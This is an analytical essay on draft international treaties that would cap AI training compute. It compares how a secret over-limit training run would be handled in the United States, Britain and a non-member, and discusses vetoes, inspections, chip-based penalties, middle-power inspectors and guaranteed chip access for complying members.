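### The same training run in three countries

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit in the MIRI draft. About 5,000 H100s could do this in a month, and renting them would cost roughly $7 million. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000 such chips, so they might miss a site half that size. An employee sends proof of the training run to the Chinese government.

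| | In the United States | In Britain, a member and American ally | In a country outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Obey the limit (Article IV) and declare the chips (Article V) | The same | None, but members would normally refuse to sell it chips (Article VI) |
| Chance to explain | Five days (Article XI) | Five days (Article XI) | None guaranteed |
| Inspection | The United States can block it (Article X) | The United States can block it (Article X) | Members have no right of entry |
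| Finding of a breach | The United States can block it (Article XI) | The United States can block it (Article XI) | Not required before members act |
| Action by one member | Allowed on credible evidence (Article XII) | Allowed on credible evidence (Article XII) | Allowed on credible evidence (Article XII) |

If the breach happened in the United States, China could not get an official finding without American consent. It could still act alone under Article XII, which permits sanctions, sabotage of data centres and, as a last resort, military strikes. But China would be unlikely to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and would more probably resume its own training or threaten to leave the agreement.

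If the United States agreed to an inspection of a British site, Britain would have to open it within 24 hours, and the council could later order Britain to surrender chips. If the United States refused, the formal process would stop. Brazil has no patron on the council, so it could expect both leaders to vote for an inspection. Sparing Britain but not Brazil would be selective enforcement in the strict sense.

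The country outside the agreement would be worst off. Article II presumes that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which could lead to action under Article XII. Members also promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. That promise cannot remove a non-member's rights under the UN Charter, and many lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not imminent. Staying out of the agreement may be a good reason to deny a country chips, but members should still ask its government for an explanation.

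The book's draft would treat the three cases more evenly because it gives nobody a veto. Its council has seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and eight votes are enough to order an inspection. To block an inspection, the United States would need seven other members to withhold their votes. Even with Britain and France on its side, it would need five of the ten elected members. China, with Russia's support, would need six. Either country could also delay an inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors, since both drafts require the inspected country to approve the team.

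### Penalties through chips

The Secure Chips Agreement would not ban the training run but would require a national regulator to assess it. A country without adequate regulation would lose access to new chips. This penalty would work because older chips soon become uncompetitive, but it would fall mainly on importers. The United States also relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands could easily cut off the country that protects it.

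Belfield accepts that critics could accuse the scheme of creating an unfair divide like the NPT's, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, and suggests that the United States and its allies run frontier training as a joint project. Countries outside that project might have to regulate their own developers while the allies trained the most capable models. Those countries would at least know what they had to do to regain access to chips, which American export controls have not always made clear.

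Enforcing the compute pause through hardware could treat states more equally. A chip with a built-in limit would stop any training run that exceeded it, in any country and without a vote. But Al Ramiah and colleagues expect tamper-proof versions to need several years of research, and a developer might evade the limit by splitting a run into smaller ones. An easier version would give each chip a fixed amount of computation and require a new licence when that ran out, but whoever issued the licences could favour some countries.

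The draft agreements' export rules leave even more room for favouritism. Chip quotas would depend on geopolitics as well as safety and development, so officials could give an ally a larger quota without breaking any rule. The choice of forum would also matter, because the UN includes China and developing countries, while the G7 includes neither.

### Inspecting the leaders first

Negotiators could reduce some of these inequalities by starting inspections at the largest data centres, most of which are in the United States and China. MIRI considers a timetable in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the following 30. The main drawback is delay, because the 5,000-chip site in the example would come after both groups, and its developer could finish the forbidden run before inspectors arrived. MIRI also warns that a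 staged timetable would give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

Inspecting the leaders first would achieve little if they could keep inspectors out of their military data centres. The MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, and its commentary acknowledges that different treatment could damage the agreement if countries saw it as unfair. It could help to bar inspectors from demanding more access from any member than the United States and China allowed at comparable sites. Each refusal by a leader would then weaken inspection everywhere, which would give the leaders a reason to open their own sites. However, a leader might refuse anyway and ruin inspection for everyone.

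As with the Cold War missile treaties, each leading state has a strong reason to accept early inspection by the other, because its own inspectors would get into the other's data centres sooner. It would have less reason to admit inspectors from anywhere else.

### Findings that no single state can block

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could collect proof of a breach, but either leader could veto its decisions. Together, the leaders would also appoint the body's director, whom they could dismiss. Negotiators could instead separate the finding of a breach from the choice of penalty, as Goldschmidt wanted for nuclear safeguards. The technical body would decide whether a run had exceeded the limit, and its finding would stand unless, say, three-quarters of the members rejected it. Governments would still choose the penalty.

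Powerful states could block appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization, so the director would need a fixed term and the right to stay until a successor arrived. A mistaken finding could start a crisis between nuclear powers, so the accused country should be able to have a second team check the evidence quickly.

A leading state that means to comply has good reason to give up its veto over findings, because its rival would lose the same veto. One that wants to keep the option of secret training would have much more to lose by giving it up. Refusal would therefore be some evidence of bad intentions, though a government might also honestly fear that its rival had placed agents on the staff.

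### Published reasons and privileges that expire

Both treaty drafts require a member that takes protective action, such as sabotage or a military strike, to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but neither requires an explanation when the council decides against an inspection. A better rule would make the council publish, within 60 days, who objected and why, and show any secret evidence to an independent reviewer.

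A leading state would find this remedy fairly easy to accept because it would keep its veto. The state could also show that it had spared an ally for a good reason, such as weak evidence. But publication might warn a suspect, and a government could use vague wording to hide favouritism.

The leaders would find it harder to accept an end date for their privileges. The MIRI council can admit new members but does not have to, and it can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Other members can complain at the review conferences every three years, but they have no power to change the council.

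An end date would be easiest to justify for a privilege with a temporary purpose. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors have to approve training in person, partly because chips cannot yet reliably report how they are being used. MIRI cites an estimate that secure chips that can do this would take two to five years to develop. The two countries' power to approve training runs could therefore end after five years, unless the technical body found the chips were not ready.

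Each leader might agree to an end date because it would want the other's inspectors out of its laboratories. A government may also care less about a loss that its successors will bear. However, a leader could threaten to withdraw as the date approached, and an end date would be of little use if the leaders could postpone it by themselves. NPT members had a similar deadline because the treaty originally ran for 25 years, but they gave up that leverage when they extended it indefinitely in 1995.

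### Inspectors from middle powers

Countries that trust neither Washington nor Beijing might be more willing to trust inspectors from elsewhere. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that "technological swing states" such as South Korea, Singapore and India can mediate between the two. Even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it behaves as it does, so governments have to rely more on audits and certificates. Tran thinks this gives influence to technically capable countries that both sides consider credible.

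Of the three, Singapore comes closest to already being a certifier. It has published AI governance standards since 2019 and works with the United States, China and the European Union on separate issues. India has had more influence on the aims of AI governance. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it shifted attention from security towards development and inclusion.

South Korea has the technical skill to inspect AI data centres but depends heavily on both the United States and China. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix also needed American waivers to keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke those waivers. A Korean inspector who found an American company in breach could put the waivers at risk, and one who ruled against China could endanger Korean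 exports.

Tran's evidence comes from three case studies of diplomacy and regulation, and none of the three countries has inspected AI developers under a treaty. According to Tran, South Korea keeps its position ambiguous to avoid committing to either side. That would be a bad habit in an inspector, who has to reach clear findings. Singapore and India have conflicts of interest. American companies run many of Singapore's large data centres, and India cooperates with the United States on technology and has a border dispute with China.

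Mixed teams would reduce these problems. If inspectors from ten countries signed a finding together, a leader could not easily single out one government for retaliation. The agreement could also treat retaliation as a breach. However, mixed teams would let more countries learn how frontier developers work, and some might use that knowledge to build dangerous models of their own.

The leaders might accept such teams because the alternatives are worse for them. The United States would probably rather have Koreans than Chinese officials in its laboratories, and China might prefer Singaporeans to Americans. Both would still want their own inspectors, which the MIRI draft provides for, but other members would no longer have to rely only on what those inspectors report.

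### Access for members that comply

All the remedies above would restrain the leaders, but other countries also need a reason to join. Both treaty drafts would normally let members buy chips and keep using existing AI, while outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. However, neither draft requires anyone to sell, sets a price, reserves a supply for poorer members or guarantees access to AI services. The book's draft mentions help with safe uses of AI, but only through voluntary contributions.

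A firmer bargain would guarantee each complying member a minimum supply of chips and access to tested models. Suppliers could suspend the chips or access only after the technical body had found a breach, and would have to restore them once the country had corrected the breach. Suppliers could exempt hospitals from any suspension. The agreement would also need to limit how many chips each country could combine for training.

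The MIRI draft would allow a more dangerous arrangement, in which the council could switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. With only the United States and China on the council, a country that depended on those chips would have to trust two rivals not to misuse the switch together. Requiring several other members to approve each shutdown would give that country some protection, but would slow emergency responses.

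Leading states could gain customers and better cooperation with inspectors by guaranteeing other countries access to chips. The guarantee would also give those countries less reason to build rival chip industries. But the United States would have to stop using chip exports as leverage in unrelated disputes, and it would probably demand a large concession for this, such as earlier access to Chinese data centres.
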